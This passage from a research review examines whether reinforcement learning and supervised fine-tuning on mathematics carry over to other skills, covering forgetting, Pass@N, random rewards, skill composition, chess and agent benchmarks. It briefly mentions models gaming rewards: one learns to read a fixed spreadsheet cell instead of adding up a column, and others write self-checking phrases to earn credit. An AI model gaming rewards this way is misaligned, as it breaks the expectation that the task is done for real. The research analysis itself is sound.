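Average scores can hide opposite changes, as the English students' decline in *modus tollens* showed. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided reasoning into five skills and wrote or collected questions for each:

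- calculation, such as finding a prime factor
- enumeration, or listing every possible case
- simulation, or following a process forward in time
- fact retrieval, such as recalling the right theorem
- diagnosis, or finding the mistake in a faulty solution

One study tested the 14B models from Huan and colleagues' experiment and smaller models trained by the same recipe. RL on mathematics changed the five skills (calculation, fact retrieval, simulation, enumeration and diagnosis) fairly evenly, in physics as well as in mathematics, while SFT changed them unevenly. In the 4B model, SFT roughly tripled the diagnosis score in mathematics, but enumeration and simulation fell below the base model's scores. In the 14B model, calculation, simulation and fact retrieval all fell. The changes were more even after SFT on long reasoning than after SFT on direct solutions. Neither SFT nor RL much improved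 performance on tasks outside reasoning.

Some of the large improvement in diagnosis may come from a habit of writing phrases that look like self-checking. To get credit, a model had to reach the right answer and explicitly check itself, and SFT on long reasoning teaches a model to write "Wait" and "Let me check" all the time. In one algebra puzzle that Huan and colleagues examined, the SFT model solved the problem correctly, wrote "Where did I go wrong?", and then solved it several more times.

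Bai and colleagues also report that SFT and RL changed about 98% of a model's weights by similar amounts, and conclude that the training objective matters more than the size of the change. The figures for the three 14B models are suspiciously close, with exactly 55.23% of one type of weight changed in each. They may partly reflect something the three comparisons share, so this part of the argument is weak.

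### Why RL forgets less than SFT

The most convincing explanation for the difference is that in RL the model trains on text it generated itself, which researchers call on-policy training, while in ordinary SFT it trains on text from another source.

Suppose a base model solves an equation by factoring in 40% of its attempts and by the quadratic formula in 10%, and gets it wrong in the rest. RL rewards both correct methods, so the trained model might factor 79% of the time, use the formula 20% of the time and fail 1% of the time. If the base model is instead trained with SFT on solutions from a teacher that always uses the formula, it might use the formula 94% of the time, factor 5% of the time and fail 1% of the time. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but SFT has also shifted the model from factoring, its usual method, to the formula.

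Researchers measure the distance between the old and new behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln [p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, q(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all possible answers. In the example, the KL divergence is about 1.6 after RL and 2.6 after SFT.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as the model got better at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. The KL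 divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and 96% in a much smaller network trained to tell even digits from odd ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test whether RL itself was necessary. They found the set of correct labels that would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, and after SFT on those labels it forgot even less than after RL. A model given SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also retained as much as the RL-trained model had. In their comparisons, forgetting depended on the source of the text and not on whether the model also learned from failed attempts, which is another possible explanation for why RL forgets less.

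*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this, reporting that SFT causes much less forgetting when the training examples are the model's own outputs, refreshed after each pass through the data. Huan and colleagues measured KL divergences of 0.084 on mathematics and 0.019 on instruction-following for their RL model, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the SFT model with direct solutions. The final version of their paper, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (ICML 2026), names on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

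SFT on solutions from another source can also transfer under better conditions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long reasoning, scores outside the trained subject first fall, then recover, and eventually pass the base model's. A study that stops early may therefore measure scores near their lowest point, and Huan and colleagues' SFT runs lasted only about 140 steps. In the 2026 paper, poor data and weak base models made transfer worse, but training a capable model even on worked solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, improved scores in several other subjects.

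When a model learns from a teacher model, its gains don't have to come from the subject it was trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own attempts and a stronger model corrects them word by word. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students improved at mathematics even when all the questions were about code or science, and that the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject. The students evidently learned the teacher's general way of working. RL with an automatic check is a cleaner test of the effect of mathematics training, because the only outside information the model receives is whether its answer is right.

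RL on mathematics is fairly safe for a model's other abilities, but there is much less evidence that it improves them. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, it left scores about where they were on benchmarks that included programming exercises and general knowledge. Their model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from practice at answering questions. This result fits the calculation without the outliers better than it fits the original index of 84.

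### From new contest problems to unscored work

Several experiments have found that mathematics training produces large gains on new problems of the same kind. There is surprisingly little evidence about its effect on other mathematics. All four mathematics benchmarks used by Huan and colleagues consist of short-answer problems, and none of these studies tested whether training on such problems helps a model write better proofs.

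Mathematics training produces some far transfer to other kinds of reasoning. Science scores rose in most of the experiments, while programming scores rose in some and fell in others, depending on the starting model and the difficulty of the problems. Scores on logic puzzles barely improved until the model practised them directly. None of the experiments asked people to judge unscored work, such as useful advice or a research plan. The closest abilities they tested were following instructions and holding a conversation, and the RL model gained less than a point on IFEval.

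A better experiment would start with several models from different developers that already answer in the required formats. Researchers would randomly assign copies of each to RL on mathematics, the same amount of RL on another domain, or an active control that rewards a clear, correctly formatted answer whether or not it is right. Several runs in each group would show how much the results vary by chance. The tests would cover all four distances, with more than one test for each ability and graders that accept any clear answer. People who did not know which model was which would judge the unscored work. If the mathematics group beat both of the others on programming and on advice to the shop owner, the gains would come from the mathematics itself. If all three groups improved equally, the benefit would come from learning to answer questions, which training on almost any subject would teach.

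## Whether training adds abilities or selects among existing ones

RL on mathematics may teach a model something new, or only make it more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem.

### Giving the base model more attempts

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. RL makes the model use the first problem's method more often and stop using the second's, so the trained model solves the first problem in 90% of its attempts and the second in none. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one, so Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. If training had added new methods and left the old ones alone, Pass@256 would not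 have fallen. Higher Pass@1 with lower Pass@N therefore suggests that training selected among methods the base model already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models were ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, SFT on solutions from a stronger model increased the range of problems a model could solve.

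Lucky guesses can inflate a score that counts a problem as solved if any one of many attempts is right. AIME answers have 1,000 possible values, so random guessing would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. Of 25 elementary problems that the base model rarely solved, it reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on 24. The RL model did so on 23 out of 25. The researchers could check only a handful of AIME problems, but most of the base model's successes there also came from sound reasoning.

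*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same idea. A 1.5B model got 29 elementary problems wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Most of the internal changes during training concerned formatting and came within the first 50 steps, though a modest improvement in reasoning built up later.

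### Longer training and harder problems

Later experiments suggest that the result depends on how long RL lasts and which problems it uses. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a run of several thousand steps on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while Pass@1 kept climbing. The paper attributes the early rise to dormant methods learned in pretraining, and concludes that RL cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data. Some of the rise may also come from the model learning to finish its answers in the required form. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the opposite order, in which the range of solvable problems shrinks at first and grows only if training continues.

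A stable total can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during RL, but a larger number stopped being solved. Chance explains part of this. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. The paper's other experiment is more convincing. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on problems the model already solved frequently could lower it.

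Another explanation for the narrowing is that many models are trained on solutions to the same questions during SFT, before RL begins. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32. But Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to RL, and their base models often needed more than 32 attempts per question to match the RL-trained versions.

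*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, RL raised Pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming heavily, so standard benchmarks in these subjects don't meet the first condition. Researchers who use them will tend to find that RL selects among existing abilities.

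### Random rewards as a placebo

If RL mostly brings out existing abilities, it may not need accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose pretraining emphasized mathematics. They trained copies of it on the same problems with different rewards, some of them useless or wrong. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500, the set of mostly easier contest problems, and gained as follows:

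| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss are the closest thing in this research to a placebo, although they still change the model's weights. The model trained with correct rewards scored 29 points higher than the base model, but only about 8 points higher than the model trained with random rewards. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend routinely including a random-reward group as a control.

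The results varied widely between models and tests. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. The AIME 2025 questions appeared after developers had collected the models' training data. On that test, correct rewards clearly outperformed the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards made Qwen more likely to write its reasoning as computer code, even though it could not run the code. Answers containing code were right 60.9% of the time, and other answers 28.0%. During training, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points to the score, and using code every time would have added 11.5. Training with random rewards added 21.4 points, so more frequent use of code cannot explain the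 whole gain.

Random rewards contain no information about which habit is better, so something else must favour the common one. Shao and colleagues point to a limit in the RL algorithm that stops an update from changing a word's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Common habits can therefore grow at the expense of rare ones.

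Other researchers doubt that this effect is large enough to explain the results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes two other explanations. First, the test questions may have leaked into pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Second, random rewards may do less harm to a strong model because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded.

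The base model's starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen scored worse when questions were put in a standard template, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that papers often understate the base model's score, and that RL should at least beat what a user can get without training by prompting the base model properly.

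Leaked questions do not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen material. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which version had written the responses, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but it was the best of 16, and nobody could have identified it without knowing the right answers.

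In another experiment, they trained the model on problems made of random characters. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the characters, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from these inputs, so the improvement must have come from what it already knew. This shows that RL can work by selecting among existing abilities, but it doesn't show that this is all RL does when the rewards are correct.

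### The same mathematics, two different models

The most detailed account of selection comes from an October 2026 paper by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (a different group from the one that built GURU). They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, which came from Huan and colleagues' study. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

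| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
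| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Outside mathematics, Gemma's and Qwen's scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of 14 benchmarks, although a few of these changes were tiny. The same training evidently doesn't have the same effect on every model. But the two models differed in more than their family. Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already learned to follow instructions, and it improved so little at mathematics that it had little to transfer.

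The scores also bear on the earlier suspicion that Huan and colleagues' large gain in planning came from answer format. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 54.3% on ACPBench here but 10.7% in their study, so how the researchers ran the test changed the score by more than 40 points.

Some losses look like a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge. Before training, Qwen answered one request for facts about axolotls with a single correct tool call. Afterwards, it made the same call, then imitated the rest of the conversation and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong.

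#### Fewer routes to an answer

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after training. They collected 16 responses from each version of the model on each of 240 questions, and used another language model to group the responses by their main method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. On one programming question, for example, the base model used three methods and the trained model always used binary search.

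However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This does not establish that training added new methods, because 16 responses can miss routes that the base model sometimes takes. A route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in the sample. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, so the 12.7% should be compared with the share of responses in that batch that follow such routes.

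With 1,024 attempts per problem, the results went both ways:

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 |
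| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

The AIME figures are very weak evidence. Each contest has 30 problems, so a change of 6.7 points is two problems. Qwen's two changes therefore come from four problems, and three of those depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024, which random guessing could easily produce.

BoxNet is better evidence because its task, planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is hard to solve by guessing. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. The paper shows one plan from before training, which delivered only one of the three boxes. Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet still fell, because the model became less reliable on the problems it could already solve.

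### A formula for selection

Cheng and colleagues explain these results by treating problem solving as two steps. The model first picks a strategy from a fixed collection, such as searching through every case or simplifying an equation, and then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely and the others less likely. It keeps the base model's proportions among the strategies that survive, so if the base model used one of them twice as often as another, the trained model does too.

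On a new problem, the model applies these changed preferences to the extent that the problem resembles the ones it trained on. Whether this helps depends on which strategies the new problem needs. Let S be the strategies that training favoured for problems like this one, and M the strategies that are valid for it. Then

success after training = P(S and M) / P(S)

where P is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy in the set. The top of the fraction counts only strategies that are both favoured and valid, and the bottom counts all the favoured ones.

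Suppose the base model picks one of three strategies, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is valid for the new problem. Before training, the model succeeds 30% of the time.

| Strategies favoured by training | Calculation | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) | 0.375 |
| Second and third | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) | 0.6 |
| First only | 0 / 0.5 | 0 |

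The model learns no new strategy in any of these cases, but the same problem can become easier, much easier or impossible. The outcome also depends on how likely the base model was to use each strategy before training. If another model started with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, favouring the last two strategies would raise its success only from 0.3 to 0.33. In this way, the same mathematics problems could affect Qwen and Gemma differently.

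Like Thorndike's theory of identical elements, the formula predicts transfer only where two tasks share something, here a strategy. It adds an explanation for negative transfer, because strengthening one strategy makes the others less likely. Nobody can yet list a real model's strategies for a new kind of task in advance, and the same is true of Thorndike's elements, so Cheng and colleagues mostly use their theory to interpret results they already have.

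The formula rests on strong assumptions:

- The collection of strategies is fixed, so training cannot add one.
- Training continues until the model has fully learned its training problems, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model.
- The training problems do not interfere with one another, and the features by which the model recognizes similar problems do not change.
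- A valid strategy always leads to the right answer. (A more general version lets strategies fail sometimes, but training doesn't make the model any better at carrying them out on the new problem.)

Real training satisfies none of these exactly. The first and last also rule out new abilities from the start, so the theory can show that selection is enough to produce a pattern, but not that training added no new abilities.

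Its most useful result is that coverage, the range of problems a model can solve within a given number of attempts, can grow without any new strategy. For example, a model with a 0.05% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If selection raises the chance per attempt to 0.1%, that figure becomes 64%. Coverage can also shrink while the model is learning something new, if other strategies disappear. Changes in Pass@1024, which measures coverage at 1,024 attempts, are therefore weaker evidence about whether a model has gained new abilities than they seem.

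The theory also fits the earlier finding that SFT tends to cause more forgetting, because SFT strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. When Cheng and colleagues trained both models on solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen on 10. The solutions were probably closer to what Qwen would have written itself.

They also addressed Patel's complaint that RL has no public trend like pretraining's. Curves fitted to the first 200 steps of training predicted mathematics scores well up to step 350. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable, so steady progress on the trained subject poorly predicted how much would transfer.

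### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence that RL can add abilities comes from tasks that require a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of operations on strings of letters. One operation might reverse a string and another might move each letter one place along the alphabet, so that doing both turns "cat" into "tac" and then "ubd". After RL on pairs of operations, the model could handle pairs it had never seen and longer chains. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Neither training the model to imitate solutions to the same problems nor RL on single operations had these effects. Yuan and colleagues say RL on single operations made the model better at each one but not at combining them.

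RL on short problems could enable a model to solve longer ones that its base version would almost never solve. Suppose a model carries out each operation reliably but passes the result to the next operation correctly only 1% of the time. It solves one two-step problem in 100, which is enough for RL to begin. A five-step problem has four such handovers, so the model solves one in 100 million. If RL on two-step problems raises the success rate of each handover to 90%, the model will solve about 66% of five-step problems. No practical number of attempts would have shown that the base model could solve five-step problems, though one could say it already had the ability because its chance was not zero.

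The effect also appears with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised a 4B model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30B model's from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on combined tasks also improve at the separate skills, but that training on separate skills doesn't reliably help with combinations.

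RL may still need the model to have seen examples of combined tasks first. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended chains of two calculations to chains of three to five only if the model had first seen worked examples of chains. Without them, RL made no progress, even though the model could do each calculation. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four string operations. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy because it had so few successes to learn from. SFT on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to 50%.

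Combining skills also seems easier than inventing a method. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that required either two skills they had practised separately or a new approach. RL greatly improved the separate skills, but the models usually failed to combine them and almost never found the new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for combining skills in programming, perhaps because the models only had to merge parts of two simulations. The models still scored close to zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

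Most of these experiments use models whose pretraining data only the developer can inspect. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on chains of simple rules for replacing symbols. After RL, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when given far more attempts. It had learned to collapse several replacements into one step and to carry out independent replacements together. Because the researchers could check every step and knew what was in the pretraining data, this is unusually clear evidence that RL can combine existing skills into a new procedure. It is less clear whether the same happens in large models pretrained on much of the internet.

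### Chess models that found unlikely moves

Chess offers similar control with a harder task. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving, followed by RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

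Because each chess position has a limited number of legal moves, the researchers could measure the probability of every move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After 750 steps of RL, the right move ranked first, although another wrong move remained likely.

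The simplest form of selection, called sharpening, cannot produce that result. It raises every probability to the same power and rescales them to add up to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most likely option becomes more likely, but the order never changes. Shen and colleagues found that the best single power for all positions accounted for only about 17% of the change in one model.

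This rules out uniform sharpening but not selection in Cheng and colleagues' sense, which can favour a rare strategy over a common one. A model that gives a move a 4% probability can also already find it, with a 93% chance of playing it at least once in 64 attempts. For the larger models, Pass@16 hardly changed during RL because the wrong moves that gained probability offset the discoveries.

The study also shows how much RL depends on pretraining. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL (rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value). Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to give to RL rose from 5% with a small compute budget to 32% with a larger one. Shen and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining when they trained a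 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

Earlier work with general language models fits this. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen and Llama models stopped improving at chess puzzles early in RL, and training on a thousand examples of expert reasoning didn't help. The models may have had too little knowledge of chess to improve further.

### How to settle the matter

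Part of the disagreement is about words. If training raises a model's success rate from one in 100 million attempts to 66 in 100, researchers can call that either a new ability or the selection of a very rare one, and still expect the same behaviour. The useful question is whether they can predict from the base model alone what the trained model can do.

Cheng and colleagues' formula makes such a test possible. Before training, researchers would sample the base model many thousands of times on programming or planning problems whose answers are hard to guess. They would record how often it uses each strategy and how often each strategy succeeds. They would use its responses to the mathematics problems to work out which strategies RL should favour, then write down the score they expect on the other tasks. They would then train several copies with correct rewards and several with random ones.

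If the copies trained with correct rewards scored about what the researchers had predicted, selection would be enough to explain the result. If they did much better, the researchers could use the records to find out why. Training would have added an ability whether the copies were carrying out the same strategies as before more accurately or using a strategy that never appeared in the base model's responses.

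## Whether more varied training tasks carry further

Most of the mathematics experiments trained a model on one kind of task. Amodei expects much wider transfer once training covers many kinds of task, as do Barnett and colleagues. Researchers have begun to look for this transfer in agents, which are models that complete multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet program or a command line.

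### Why variety might matter

Suppose a model is trained on spreadsheets that always have the total in cell B12. It can earn the full reward by reading B12, without learning to add up a column. If the layout changes, it needs a new shortcut. If learning the general method takes as much training as learning ten shortcuts, the shortcuts take less training when there are five layouts but more when there are fifty.

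Raventós and colleagues (2023) found a threshold of this kind in a small network. Each task had a hidden rule for turning inputs into outputs, and the network had to predict the next output from a few examples. Suppose, as a simple case, that the training rules were only "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the network is then shown that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. A network that has memorized its two rules will use the closer one and predict 8 for an input of 4, while one that has learned to work out the multiplier will predict 12. With few training rules, the network behaved like one that had memorized them. Above a certain number of rules, it behaved like one that works out the rule from the examples, and could handle rules it had never seen.

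All the rules in that experiment had the same form, so the new rules closely resembled the old ones. Variety made a general method worth learning, but only a method for that type of problem. Practice at office work can help with programming in the same way only if some method works for both.

### From coding to other coding

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen reported on transfer within programming in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (October 2026). They used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model already specialized in programming, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to make a requested change to a real software project. In the other 700, it had to produce something at a command line. Hidden tests gave partial credit, so meeting 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, but the model got no credit if it broke any part of a project that had worked before.

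They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main difference from training | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | None in format | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Larger features to build | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
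| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | As above; a revision of version 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Whole systems that take hours; unfamiliar harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The score rose on all six benchmarks. Four of them (all but SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1) came out after the company had collected its training tasks, so nobody could have modelled the tasks on them. The largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is the least certain because it comes from solving four more of the 20 tasks.

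Three of the six intervals include zero, but the pooled gain, counting the last two Terminal-Bench versions once, is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test tasks. The intervals don't cover luck in training, though, and Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once. They also took two of the base model's scores from public leaderboards. When they ran the base model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5%, compared with 31.0% on the leaderboard. They never ran it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so a difference in set-up could account for part of the gain there.

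The experiment is good evidence that training on some coding tasks improves performance on others, which is fairly near transfer. It can't show whether variety helped, because no comparison model was trained on the same number of tasks of a single kind. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and sells training data to AI developers, so the company would profit from the conclusion that a small set of expert-written tasks can improve a model substantially.

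### From office work to software

Another Surge AI experiment, from August 2026, tested transfer between less similar tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, another open model, on 363 tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and a successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

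Ritchie and colleagues give no interval for this gain of 5.8 points. A standard calculation for 731 tasks puts it between about 1.5 and 10 points, again leaving out luck in training, since there was only one run. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the base model had failed. If those counts come from the same test runs as the scores, it also failed about 35 that the base model had solved. (The counts may come from different runs. They include 12 newly solved tasks among 40 office tasks reserved for testing, but the reported score of 27.5% means that the trained model solved only 11 of the 40 in all.)

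*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same training run, adds results from four other benchmarks. Scores rose by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, which all test the use of software tools, and by 2.8 on Terminal-Bench 2. Toolathlon is the least independent of the four because it inspired the training tasks, which reuse some of its tools.

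The companion paper also reveals several ways the software score could have risen without much transfer from office work:

- Before RL, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. As with distillation, the gain may come from copying the teacher's general way of working. Mehta and colleagues did not test the model between the two stages.
- The training categories included work at a command line. This isn't software engineering, but an agent needs it to inspect a project and run its tests.
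- The reward encouraged effort. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for calling tools, using several different ones and finishing normally. A model that gives up less often would solve more tasks of any kind.

A gain between office work and software repair is still more surprising than a gain from one coding benchmark to another, because the two have little subject matter in common. But both required the model to use tools over many steps, so they are more similar than they sound.

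The experiment came closest to testing variety, unintentionally, when the researchers continued RL for a second and third pass over the same 363 tasks. The second pass brought no improvement, and the third made the model worse. The researchers suggest that new tasks would have helped more than repetition, which is plausible, but they did not try it.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

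If variety matters, training in a single environment should transfer poorly. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with two small Qwen models and five environments: WebShop (buying products on an imitation shopping site), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a text version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid world). They trained a copy of each model in one environment at a time. The larger model's scores changed as follows, in points:

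| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The larger model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 in the others, while the smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Most of the transfer was positive, but on average it was less than a tenth of the direct gain.

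Some of the transfer has an obvious source. The base model tended to paste WebShop's whole instruction into the search bar. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points. The worst loss, a fall from 28.6% to 10.3% on WebShop after training on BabyAI, is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. But the smaller model had the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4%.

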